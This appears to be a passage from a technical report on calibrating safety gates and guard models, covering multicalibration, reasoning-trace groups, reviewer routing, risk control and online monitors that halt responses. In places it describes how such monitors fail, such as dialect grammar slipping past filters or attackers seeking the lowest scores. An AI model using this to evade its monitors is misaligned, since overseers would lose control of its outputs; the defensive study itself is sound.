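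For the same reason, "jailbreaks" is a poor group, because membership almost determines the outcome. The operator can instead define groups by features that jailbreaks share with harmless requests, such as role-play, encoded text or words typical of attacks. These features cause false alarms as well as misses. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guard model Granite Guardian flagged 1.8 percent of harmless prompts with one word typical of attacks and 10.6 percent of those with three.

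A guard's calibration can also depend on which model wrote the response. Liu and colleagues grouped responses to jailbreaks by the model that produced them. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2 percent on responses from Qwen and 37.3 percent on those from Koala. Llama Guard's ranged from 10.5 percent for Llama 2 to 49.4 percent for Solar. Each model supplied only 33 to 69 responses, which is too few for precise comparisons. With 60 responses spread evenly over six bins and 75 percent accuracy in each, even a perfectly calibrated guard would have an apparent ECE of about 11 percent. The largest differences are hard to explain by noise alone, but it could account for many of the smaller ones.

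A company always knows which of its models wrote a response, so it can treat each model as a group. The prompt may matter at least as much as the model. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe responses with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. With the unsafe prompts, WildGuard flagged an additional 31 percent of the responses and Qwen3Guard an additional 42 percent. The verdicts of two guards that use separate instructions for prompts and responses barely changed. Liu and colleagues had already found that Llama Guard models were much more likely to call a blank response unsafe if the prompt was unsafe. Safe responses to harmful prompts, including refusals, are therefore likely to cause false alarms. An operator can check for this by grouping responses by the guard's verdict on the prompt.

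### Dialect and identity

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews studies of how moderation systems treat dialects. In one, classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Words for social groups can also become false signals of toxicity if they appear too often in abusive training examples.

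Dialect can also cause misses. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested image generators' safety filters on five dialects of English and found that dialect grammar alone could get content past them. A correction that lowers the score for every request in a dialect would make such misses more common.

Most of these studies measured error rates, not calibration. Even a calibrated score can have different false alarm rates in two groups if harm is more common in one of them. The findings are a good reason to collect labels, but they don't show which correction a particular score needs.

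The labels may be biased too. In one study from the review, annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. Suppose the true rate of harmful requests is 0.3 percent both in a dialect and in general, and reviewers miss 10 percent of harmful requests. If they wrongly mark 0.4 percent of harmless requests as harmful in general but 0.8 percent in the dialect, the observed rates of harm are 0.67 percent in general and 1.07 percent in the dialect. A score multicalibrated to these labels would build the reviewers' bias into the gate, which would send every request in the dialect to review while answering similar requests from everyone else.

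*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reduces this problem by using annotators fluent in African American Vernacular English. Measured against their labels, an emotion classifier's false positive rate for anger was 60 percent in that dialect and 25 percent in General American English. The same method would suit a safety gate, though this classifier isn't one.

The group is also hard to recognise. A word list can find mentions of identity, but *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that moderation systems disproportionately flag text resembling African American English even when the text doesn't mention race. Finding those cases requires another classifier, which will make its own mistakes. An operator may prefer to use dialect groups only in audits, with speakers who identify their own dialect.

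### Groups built from reasoning traces

Many models write out a reasoning trace before they answer, and Fedorova and colleagues used these traces to build internally important groups. A second model, Gemma4-31B, read each trace and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier claim or gave reasons for more than one answer. Each question defined a group, and the groups could overlap.

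Grouping answers by their reasoning traces can reveal errors that calibration by topic misses. After multicalibration by topic, 87 of Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions had a score (the estimated probability that the answer was correct) between 0.7 and 0.8. Their average score was 76 percent and their accuracy was 75 percent, so the score seemed well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50 percent when the trace presented several answers as plausible, and 91 percent for the rest. The average score was about 76 percent in both groups, so it was too high in the first group and too low in the second, and these errors cancelled in the overall average.

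The table shows the Brier score (the mean squared error of the confidence scores) on MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and two sets of factual questions.

| Groups used for correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers as one group | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
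| Traces | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and traces | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding trace groups to topic groups improved results on all four benchmarks, by 4.5 percent on PopQA to 15.0 percent on MMLU-Pro. Traces alone did better than topics alone on three of the four. The largest gain over the uncorrected score still came from treating all answers as one group, which needs no information about topics or traces.

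Running a second model on every trace slows down a gate. Fedorova and colleagues also tried simple features, such as the length of the trace and how often it contained words like "perhaps". Combined with topics, these features gave a Brier score of 0.118 on MMLU and achieved about 60 percent of the improvement from the ten questions.

They prove that an added group can lower the Brier score only if it is internally important, but such a group can also raise it. In their example, three equally common types of case have true rates of 1, 0 and 0.6 and scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two types, the algorithm corrects both and ends with scores of 1, 0 and 0.2, which gives an excess squared error of 0.05. If the operator adds a group that contains all cases, the largest available correction raises both scores of 0.2 to 0.8. All three types then have a score of 0.8,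 and the algorithm stops there because the example uses a loose tolerance. The excess squared error is then 0.24.

### Better on average, worse in one topic

On the BeaverTails safety task, Fedorova and colleagues added five questions about safety reasoning, such as whether the trace described a specific way the response could cause harm.

| Groups used for correction | Brier score | Average topic error | Worst topic's error |
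|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.166 | 0.047 | 0.552 |
| Topics | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| Traces, ten questions | 0.118 | 0.019 | 0.214 |
| Traces, fifteen questions | 0.108 | 0.016 | 0.177 |
| Topics and traces, ten questions | 0.106 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Topics and traces, fifteen questions | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 |

The Brier score was lowest with fifteen questions, but the worst topic's error rose from 0.068 (standard error 0.017) to 0.106 (standard error 0.023). This means the typical gap grew from 0.26 to 0.33, though chance could explain the increase.

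If the increase is real, a gate could lose more in that topic than it gains elsewhere. If a gap of 0.33 occurred just below the running example's threshold for answering, the average loss per answered request would be more than 30, compared with 1 for review. The Brier score wouldn't reveal this if the topic was small. An operator can guard against it by setting a limit on the held-out error in each externally important topic and adding trace groups only if every topic stays within its limit. By that standard, ten questions are the safer choice here, although they hardly improve the Brier score.

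Traces alone left errors of 0.177 or more in the worst topic, so they can't replace topic groups.

The method requires only that the trace's properties remain statistically related to the score's errors, even if the trace doesn't describe the model's real computation. Suppose an operator corrects the 87 computer-security scores to either 0.50 or 0.91, but the relationship then disappears and accuracy is 75 percent in both groups. The scores are now wrong by 25 and 16 percentage points, respectively. Their mean squared error is about 0.04 higher than it would be with topic groups alone, which is exactly the amount by which the correction used to lower it.

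The result could be worse if the model stopped writing down alternatives. Every answer in this range would then get a score of 0.91, 16 points too high. In a safety gate, a similar change could move many harmful requests into the answer region. Fedorova and colleagues point out that their method doesn't itself encourage misleading traces, because nobody trains the model on the corrected scores. But other training could change what the traces contain.

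### How costs move the thresholds

The running example's gate answers when 100p is below 1. If a miss has a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, this condition becomes

1,000p < 1, or p < 0.001

The threshold for answering is therefore ten times lower. The threshold for refusing stays at 0.80, because the example's reviewer never makes a mistake and a refusal also prevents the harm. If the reviewer lets through one harmful request in ten, review has an expected loss of 1 + 100p, and refusing becomes better when

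5(1 − p) < 1 + 100p, or p > 0.038

The last column of the table gives the number of randomly chosen cases an operator must label, finding none harmful, to show with 95 percent confidence that the harm rate is below the threshold for answering. That threshold assumes a perfect reviewer.

| Loss from a miss | Perfect reviewer: answer below | Perfect reviewer: refuse above | Reviewer misses one in ten: answer below | Reviewer misses one in ten: refuse above | Labels needed |
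|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.011 | 0.27 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.0011 | 0.038 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.80 | 0.00011 | 0.0040 | 30,000 |

Changing the loss per miss also changes which calibration errors matter. In the rare-harm example, the 10,000 requests wrongly scored 0.005 caused an avoidable loss of 40,000. With a loss of 1,000 per miss, they cause no avoidable loss because the gate sends them to review.

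The other 990,000 requests, with a score of 0.001, are now exactly at the threshold. If their harm rate is also 0.001, answering them all and reviewing them all each have a total loss of 990,000. But if the rate is 0.0012, answering them has a loss of 1,188,000, which is 198,000 more than review. When a miss had a loss of 100, this error of 0.0002 would not have changed the gate's best action.

An operator who is unsure of the loss from a miss can calculate the threshold for the lowest and highest plausible values. If that loss is between 100 and 1,000, the threshold for answering is between 0.001 and 0.01 with a perfect reviewer. Calibration matters most for scores in and around that range.

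### Counting confident errors

A gate usually acts without review when a score is close to 0 or 1, so its errors there may go unnoticed. Lek and colleagues therefore report an overconfident error rate, the share of all cases that receive a wrong verdict with confidence above 90 percent.

They introduce a guard called LLaDA-Guard. Most guards predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" after reading a text. LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them under each label. Its score is

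p = σ(log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe))

This formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so an operator would have to adjust the score for traffic in which harm is rare. LLaDA-Guard averaged an ECE of 0.088 across seven benchmarks, compared with 0.138 for the largest version of Qwen3Guard, and made fewer overconfident errors.

Other results in the paper show why ECE can't replace a separate count. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same average ECE (0.127 and 0.126), but their average log losses were 1.69 and 0.50. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label, so a wrong verdict adds 2.3 if its confidence is 0.9 and 9.2 if its confidence is 0.9999. The difference in log loss suggests that Llama Guard 4 made more errors with extreme confidence.

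The overconfident error rate is also flawed, because temperature scaling can lower it without correcting any verdicts. For example, a temperature of 2.7 would reduce the confidence of a wrong verdict from 0.95 to 0.75, and the verdict would no longer count as an overconfident error. The error rate among confident answers only is a better comparison. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) uses a measure of this kind for confidence expressed in words. When GPT-4o worded an answer confidently, it was wrong 11 percent of the time in English and 18 percent of the time in Mandarin.

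The rate also combines misses with false alarms, and a miss can be far more serious. When harm is rare, the rate can look excellent even if the gate misses every harmful request. In the rare-harm example, the gate answers all 1,490 harmful requests, each with a confidence of at least 0.995 that it is harmless, but these misses are only 0.15 percent of the million requests. For a safety gate, the most useful measure is the share of harmful cases that fall in the answer region, with harmless cases in the refuse region counted separately.

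The 90 percent cutoff may not match the gate's thresholds either. In the running example, the gate answers only if the score is below 0.01, meaning more than 99 percent confidence that the request is harmless. A harmful request with a score of 0.08 would count as an overconfident error, but the gate would send it for review.

### When average loss is a disputed guide

The calculations so far require a number for the loss from a miss. For the most severe harms, people may disagree about that number by a factor of a thousand or more. Suppose an attack would do a billion dollars of damage. If one harmful request in a million leads to such an attack because the gate answered it, the average loss from a miss is 1,000 dollars. If the figure is one in a thousand, the average is a million dollars. Labels that mark requests as harmful or harmless don't help settle which figure is right.

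The operator can calculate the break-even loss from a miss instead of choosing an exact figure for that loss. If review has a loss of 1 and a group's harm rate is q, answering is better than review only if the loss from a miss is below 1/q. If n randomly chosen cases from the group are labeled and none is harmful, q is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so the labels support answering only if the loss from a miss is below about n/3. If a review costs 2 dollars, 3,000 such labels support answering when a miss does less than about 2,000 dollars of damage on average. For an average loss of a million dollars, the operator would need about 1.5 million such labels.

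Even if everyone agreed on the size of each loss, some people would object to averaging them. In an average, one disaster with a loss of a million counts the same as 10,000 misses with a loss of 100 each. But an operator can learn from the first few small misses and change the gate, while a disaster may be irreversible. An average also doesn't show who bears the losses. Each false alarm may cause only a small loss, but if the same dialect speakers face them every day, they can reasonably complain that the average doesn't reflect how they are treated.

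Blocking every biology question would prevent some misuse, but it would also stop students and medical researchers from getting help. Any threshold that lets some requests through and blocks others implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a wrongly blocked request, even if nobody states it. Writing that judgment down lets other people challenge it.

A compromise is to limit the miss rate for the most severe topics and minimise average loss within that limit. This depends less on calibration, because the operator can choose the threshold from how the score ranks known harmful requests. But to show with 95 percent confidence that the gate misses fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests, the operator needs about 300 that resemble real attacks, and the gate has to catch them all.

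## Does a calibrated score send the right cases to review?

Real reviewers make mistakes and have time for only some cases, unlike the reviewer in most of the running example, who is always right and always available. A calibrated score gives the chance that a request is harmful, but the benefit of reviewing it also depends on whether the reviewer will judge it correctly.

### The value of a review

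The value of reviewing a case is

value of review = expected loss without review − expected loss with review

In the running example, the gate can answer or refuse without review, so the loss is the smaller of 100p and 5(1 − p). If the reviewer lets through a fraction m of harmful requests and refuses a fraction f of harmless ones, the loss with review is 1 + 100p·m + 5(1 − p)·f. The table compares two requests with the same calibrated score of 0.04.

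| Request | m | f | Loss without review | Loss with review | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the reviewer's field | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 1.64 | 2.36 |
| Outside the reviewer's field | 0.80 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 4.68 | −0.68 |

The operator should send only the first request to this reviewer. The reviewer would let through most harmful requests like the second, so the operator would do better to answer that one directly or find a reviewer who knows the subject.

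If reviewers are scarce, the operator should start with the cases where review has the highest value, which are often not the most uncertain ones. Even with a perfect reviewer, the value of review is 1.50 at a score of 0.5 but 3.76 at 0.048, where answering and refusing have equal losses. The reviewer's skill can also change the order. If the reviewer misses half of the harmful requests scored 0.048, the value of reviewing at that score falls to 1.36. Reviewing requests scored 0.03 has a value of 2 if the reviewer always judges them correctly, so those requests should then come first.

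If every error has the same loss and review is free, the best rule is simpler. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give it as

send to the person if P(person is right | case) > P(most likely label | case)

The rule also needs an estimate of the person's accuracy on this particular case. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this estimate must be fine-grained enough to show where the person is better than the model and where they are worse. Making such an estimate becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible if the person relies on information that the system can't observe.

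### A probe that predicts whether the expert will help

Pona and colleagues directly estimate how much each input would benefit from review. In their system, Calibrate-Then-Delegate, a safety probe that takes little compute scores every input, and a larger model, the expert, acts as the reviewer. An input's delegation value is how much better the expert does than the probe on the true label. This can't be calculated while the system is running because the label is unknown, so Pona and colleagues trained a second probe to predict it from the same activations. When the prediction is above a threshold, the system calls the expert and replaces the first probe's score with the expert's.

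They tested this on detecting high-stakes inputs in four datasets: conversations about online harm, clinical notes, doctor-patient dialogues, and requests to use software tools. Both probes read the activations of a model with 1 billion parameters, and the expert had 27 billion. The comparison method took inputs in batches of 128 and sent the expert a fixed share of each batch, choosing the inputs the first probe was most uncertain about.

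With expert calls allowed on 35 percent of inputs, Calibrate-Then-Delegate raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over uncertainty-based routing. It raised AUROC, the chance that a random high-stakes input scores above a random low-stakes one, by 4.0 points. When Pona and colleagues kept the fixed share of expert calls and only replaced uncertainty with predicted delegation value, accuracy rose by 2.8 points and AUROC by 3.8, so nearly all the improvement came from the better signal. The accuracy gain was modest, at about 22 of the 793 inputs in the evaluation set.

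One example is a conversation about how to damage someone's car. The first probe classified it as low-stakes with high confidence, so it ranked only 100th of 128 by uncertainty, and the comparison method kept the wrong verdict. The second probe correctly predicted that the expert would disagree with the first and be right.

Pona and colleagues also tried a weak expert, the same small model whose activations the probes read. Its scores were worse on average than the first probe's in all four datasets. At the 35 percent budget, Calibrate-Then-Delegate still beat uncertainty-based routing by 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy. It never sent the expert more than about 35 percent of inputs, however large the budget. At an 80 percent budget, uncertainty-based routing used the full budget and did worse. At a 20 percent budget, the inputs that Calibrate-Then-Delegate sent to the weak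 expert had a positive average delegation value in every dataset, though in only two of three training runs for the clinical notes.

Part of the advantage could come from how the methods combine scores, because the comparison method averaged the two models' scores instead of replacing one with the other. But Calibrate-Then-Delegate still performed better at low and moderate budgets when both methods combined scores the same way.

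For a gate with unequal losses, delegation value is the wrong quantity to predict. In the running example, raising a harmful request's score from 0.001 to 0.05 has a delegation value of 0.049, but it moves the request from answer to review and avoids a loss of 99. Raising another harmful request's score from 0.3 to 0.7 has a delegation value of 0.4, but the gate reviews that request either way. An operator could train the second probe to predict the avoided loss instead. The test sets were also balanced between high-stakes and low-stakes inputs, so the results don't show how well the method finds rare harms.

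### Does escalation pay in content moderation?

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied when a moderation system should pass a language model's verdict to a person. They trained a simple regression model, which they call a meta-model, to predict whether the verdict is right. Its inputs include the probabilities of the possible verdicts, the language model's stated confidence, and whether it reported that the evidence or the policy was too unclear to decide.

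Bachar and colleagues report that, for GPT-4o mini on a public set of English texts, costs fell from $132 with the best uncertainty rule to $38 with the meta-model. But their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. Catching an error already avoids the loss added for a missed one, and the formula then subtracts that loss as well. Trusting every verdict costs $127 for 150 errors, or about $0.85 each, and a review costs about 0.64 times as much, or $0.54. At that rate, the meta-model's 148 reviews alone would cost about $80, more than the $38 reported in total.

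The table gives the costs with each loss counted once. The numbers of caught errors follow from the study's accuracy figures.

| Rule | Verdicts escalated | Errors caught, of 150 | Reported cost | Cost with each loss counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every verdict | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best uncertainty rule | 331 | about 117 | $132 | about $207 |
| Meta-model | 148 | about 105 | $38 | about $118 |

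The meta-model is still much cheaper than the uncertainty rule, but it saves only about 7 percent compared with no review. At these prices, a review saves money only if the verdict has more than a 64 percent chance of being wrong. About 71 percent of the verdicts that the meta-model escalated were wrong, compared with 35 percent for the uncertainty rule. If a missed error cost many times more than a review, as in the running example, both rules could save money.

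Results were less consistent on a second dataset of short videos in 12 languages. For two of the nine models there, the meta-model had a higher reported cost than trusting every verdict, even with the formula's double counting.

These tests involved no human reviewers. Bachar and colleagues assume that reviewers catch every error they are sent, so their results measure how well the system finds the model's errors, which is only part of the value of review.

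### How people do on the cases a model finds hard

For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people and an AI system to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. The system judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed with the most common one. This confidence was fairly well calibrated.

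The AI system was right on 87.7 percent of sentences, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6 percent. Using people only for the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 0.62 or lower raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. On those sentences, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the system was right 60.5 percent of the time.

Judging from the overall figures, people's accuracy was also lower on these sentences, by 11 percentage points from about 82 percent on the rest, while the system's fell by 32 points. If people's accuracy had fallen as steeply, sending them the hard sentences would have made the results worse. With confidence thresholds above 0.74, the combination did no better than the AI system alone. The gain of 1.6 points may also be slightly optimistic, because Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold for its nearly best result on the same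 sentences.

Help from the AI system raised accuracy further, to 91.3 percent, when people saw only its search results and quoted evidence. When they also saw its explanations, verdicts and confidence, they relied on it too much. Overreliance is especially dangerous after routing by confidence, because people then receive the cases on which the system is most often wrong. As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and help that included a verdict became harmful.

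### Should reviewers see the score?

A reviewer who sees a calibrated score still has to combine it with their own impression of the case. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that a reasonable reviewer can be unable to make the best decisions even when the score is perfectly calibrated. By "reasonable" they mean that a higher score or a stronger suspicion never makes the reviewer less likely to refuse.

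Suppose a reviewer receives 10,000 requests scored 0.01 and 10,000 scored 0.03, and has to answer or refuse each one.

| Score | First impression | Requests | Harmful | Loss if answered | Loss if refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | suspicious | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 4,500 |
| 0.01 | not suspicious | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 45,000 |
| 0.03 | suspicious | 5,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.03 | not suspicious | 5,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 24,500 |

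Both scores are calibrated. The best policy is to refuse only the suspicious requests scored 0.01, for a total loss of 34,500. But a reasonable reviewer who refuses those must also refuse the suspicious ones scored 0.03, which raises the loss to 38,500. This could happen if the reviewer's suspicion at the lower score comes from something the classifier didn't account for, such as the account's history, while at the higher score the suspicion and the classifier's score both come from the same alarming words.

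The remedy is to multicalibrate the score across groups defined by the reviewer's first impression. The four scores become 0.10, 0, 0.04 and 0.02, and the reviewer can refuse anything above 0.048. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that this kind of multicalibration always removes the conflict. Reviewers would have to record their impressions before seeing the score, and the operator would need labelled cases for each level of suspicion.

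*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment that tested the idea with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red. An AI system then gave its probability, and they could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI system but saw differently biased samples of cards, which changed how well its probabilities matched their own impressions. When players' first guesses were wrong, those in the two groups with a better match switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the third. Multicalibrating the probabilities to players' stated confidence helped the group with the worst match by only about 2 points. The theory therefore identifies a real problem, but multicalibration solved little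 of it in this experiment.

Other studies also suggest that reviewers may not use a calibrated score well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right only 49.8 percent of the time after seeing predictions from an AI system they knew was right about 76 percent of the time. The more confident they were beforehand, the less often they accepted a prediction that contradicted them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions when researchers adjusted calibrated scores for how people misjudge probabilities. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) finds that the probabilities that best describe an AI system's accuracy aren't necessarily the best ones for teaching people to judge cases on their own.

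An operator can therefore keep using a calibrated score to route cases and decide separately what to show reviewers. The experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that showing them evidence without a verdict is a good starting point.

### Risk control with Learn-then-Test

Estimating the value of each review takes a lot of information about reviewers. An operator can instead choose a threshold that keeps one error rate below a limit, an approach called risk control. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that works for any score, calibrated or not.

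Suppose an operator wants at least 90 percent confidence that the gate answers no more than 5 percent of harmful requests, and has 200 representative requests known to be harmful. The operator takes these steps:

1. List some candidate thresholds, and put them in order from most to least cautious before looking at the 200 requests.
2. For the first threshold, count how many of the 200 the gate would answer.
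3. Calculate the p-value, which here is the probability of so few misses if the true miss rate were 5 percent. This comes from the binomial distribution.
4. If the p-value is at most 0.10, accept the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise, stop.

| Gate answers below | Misses among 200 | Observed miss rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.0004 | accept |
| 0.003 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.009 | accept |
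| 0.01 | 5 | 2.5% | 0.062 | accept |
| 0.02 | 7 | 3.5% | 0.21 | stop |
| 0.05 | 9 | 4.5% | not tested | |

The operator can use any accepted threshold and would normally choose 0.01, which sends the fewest requests to review. Someone who looked only at the observed rates might choose 0.05, where the true miss rate could easily be above 5 percent.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order prevents the usual increase in lucky results that comes from running many tests. To accept any bad threshold, the operator must first accept the earliest bad one in the list, and that happens at most 10 percent of the time. Without a fixed order, the operator could divide the 10 percent among the five candidates and require a p-value of at most 0.02 from each, but then only the first two would pass.

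The method may find no acceptable threshold. With 40 harmful requests instead of 200, even zero misses would give a p-value of 0.13, so no threshold could pass. The operator would need at least 45 harmful requests. If the limit also counts the reviewer's mistakes, more labels may not help. A reviewer who misses 10 percent of the harmful requests they review can't keep the overall miss rate below 5 percent unless the gate automatically refuses enough harmful requests.

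Pona and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to set the thresholds in Calibrate-Then-Delegate. In one experiment, they required at least 80 percent accuracy with 90 percent confidence and repeated the procedure on 500 random splits of the data.

| | Learn-then-Test | Threshold chosen by observed error |
|---|---|---|
| Splits in which accuracy was below 80% | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Splits in which the method returned a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
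| Average share of inputs sent to the expert | 45.2% | 20.8% |

The tests cut the failure rate to well below the guaranteed limit of 10 percent. But they also made the system call the expert more than twice as often, and they produced no threshold in a third of the splits.

### Stopping a response while the model writes it

Conformal risk control is a simpler method with a weaker guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves that the method keeps an error rate below a limit on average, over all the labelled samples the operator might have drawn. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses the method in CRC Monitor, which can stop a language model mid-response.

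After each step, a separate model called a verifier estimates the probability that the response is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this score falls below a threshold λ. To limit false alarms to a rate ε, the operator uses n responses known to be safe and chooses the largest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) · (observed false alarm rate at λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

With 99 safe responses and a limit of 20 percent, this allows 19 false alarms. The added 1/(n + 1) counts the next safe response as a false alarm, whether or not it causes one. That makes at most 20 false alarms among 100 responses. The next response is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of causing a false alarm is at most 20 percent.

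This guarantee holds on average over samples. For nearly half of the possible sets of 99 responses, the chosen threshold could have a true false alarm rate slightly above 20 percent. An operator who wants 90 percent confidence for the sample drawn could use a binomial test, which would allow only 14 false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a version with this stronger kind of guarantee, and it detected fewer unsafe responses.

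They compared both versions with e-valuator, a more complicated monitor that uses the whole history of scores. The table gives approximate results for CRC Monitor at a 20 percent false alarm limit, as reported in *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article on deeplearning.ai. "Alarm after" is the average share of the response or conversation completed before a correct alarm.

| Task | CRC Monitor: detected | CRC Monitor: alarm after | e-valuator: detected | e-valuator: alarm after |
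|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 35% | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 40% | 76% | 49% |
| Harmful text, FineHarm | 99.5% | 14% | 99.5% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations, Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 26% | 54% | 55% |

CRC Monitor kept false alarms within the limit on every task, but it detected almost all the harmful text in FineHarm and only a third of the harmful conversations in another dataset. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the verifiers. The FineHarm verifier was trained on that dataset, while the verifier for the conversations was Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard. In a further test on mathematics, they replaced the verifier with the lowest token probability in each step, which takes no extra computation. At a false alarm limit of about 30 percent, detection fell from more than 90 percent to about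 50 percent.

A safety gate may need a limit on misses instead. CRC Monitor can provide one if the operator uses known unsafe responses and chooses the smallest λ that keeps the miss rate within the limit. The method then no longer limits false alarms. These were frequent when Schirmer and colleagues set a low limit on misses, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90 percent of the problems.

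Conformal risk control also requires the error to move in one direction as the threshold changes. Raising λ can only add false alarms, so CRC Monitor meets this condition. Selective risk, the error rate among cases that stay automated, may violate it. If attackers disguise their requests so that they get the lowest scores, raising the threshold for answering could add mostly harmless requests and lower the error rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the true error rate can be far above the limit. Learn-then-Test doesn't need this condition because it tests each threshold separately.

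### What a limit on one error rate leaves open

Risk control requires much less of a score than calibration does, because it relies only on how the score ranks cases. But its guarantee covers only the error rate that the operator chose. In the example with 200 harmful requests, the p-values would be the same whether the threshold of 0.01 sent 1 percent or 60 percent of ordinary traffic to review.

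The operator can test several limits at once, such as one on misses and one on the share of traffic sent to review. For each threshold, Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a p-value for each limit and use the largest, so a threshold passes only if it meets every limit. Each added limit makes it more likely that no threshold will pass.

The miss rate should also be tested separately for each group of requests. Suppose 20 of the 200 harmful requests are in another language, and all five misses at the threshold of 0.01 are among them. The overall miss rate is 2.5 percent, but the rate in that language is 25 percent. The operator needs at least 45 harmful requests in that language to test a 5 percent limit for it.

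A calibration guarantee can also easily control the wrong error rate. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) applies conformal risk control to security alerts, where the system handles some alerts and leaves the rest to analysts. The standard method limits how often the system's list of plausible labels omits the true one, including on alerts that go to an analyst anyway. At one setting, every omission was on an alert left to an analyst, and the system made no wrong automated decisions. The guarantee was valid, but the threshold was stricter than it had to be to limit wrong automated decisions.

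The operator also has to decide how strict a limit on the miss rate should be. In the running example, about 1,490 of a million requests are harmful, so a miss rate of 5 percent means about 75 misses and a loss of 7,500. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would avoid 6,000 of that loss, but is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than 6,000 reviews. The operator could use unlabelled traffic to count the extra reviews. With a calibrated score p, the operator could instead compare, for each request, the expected loss from skipping review, 100p, with the loss from a review.

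## Do the guarantees hold after deployment?

Every guarantee described so far, including the error limits from risk control, assumes that future cases will resemble the labelled ones. This assumption can fail soon after launch, because traffic changes and some users try to get past the gate.

*Shift Happens* (2021) sorts such changes by what stays the same. In a prior probability shift, the share of harmful cases changes, but harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before. In a covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but any given case is as likely to be harmful as before. In a concept shift, the same case becomes more or less likely to be harmful. An operator can often adjust a score for the first two without new labels, but usually needs them for a concept shift.

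### A change in the share of harmful cases

Suppose an operator calibrates a score on a test set in which half the cases are harmful, then uses it on traffic in which only 1 percent are. Bayes' rule gives the correction. If π is the share of harmful cases, then

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

A score of 0.5 has odds of 1. The overall odds of harm fall from 1 to 1/99, so we divide the score's odds by 99 too, which gives a corrected score of 0.01.

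| Score calibrated on the balanced test | Corrected score | Running example's action without correction | Action after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | review | answer |
| 0.50 | 0.010 | review | answer or review (equal loss) |
| 0.90 | 0.083 | refuse | review |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | refuse | refuse |

Without the correction, the gate would refuse requests scored 0.90, although eleven in twelve are harmless. The average loss would be 4.58, compared with 1 for review. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible predictor for the old data needs the correction. In tests on medical images, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that calibration error generally grew with the difference between the old and new shares.

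The correction is valid only if harmful and harmless cases each look the same as they did in the test. Safety benchmarks often violate this condition because they include harmless cases that look dangerous. Suppose that 10 percent of the harmful test cases and 10 percent of the harmless ones score 0.5. In real traffic, 10 percent of harmful requests get that score, but only 1 percent of harmless requests do, because most are obviously innocent. If 10,000 of a million requests are harmful, then 1,000 harmful and 9,900 harmless requests score 0.5. The harm rate among them is 0.092, nine times the corrected score.

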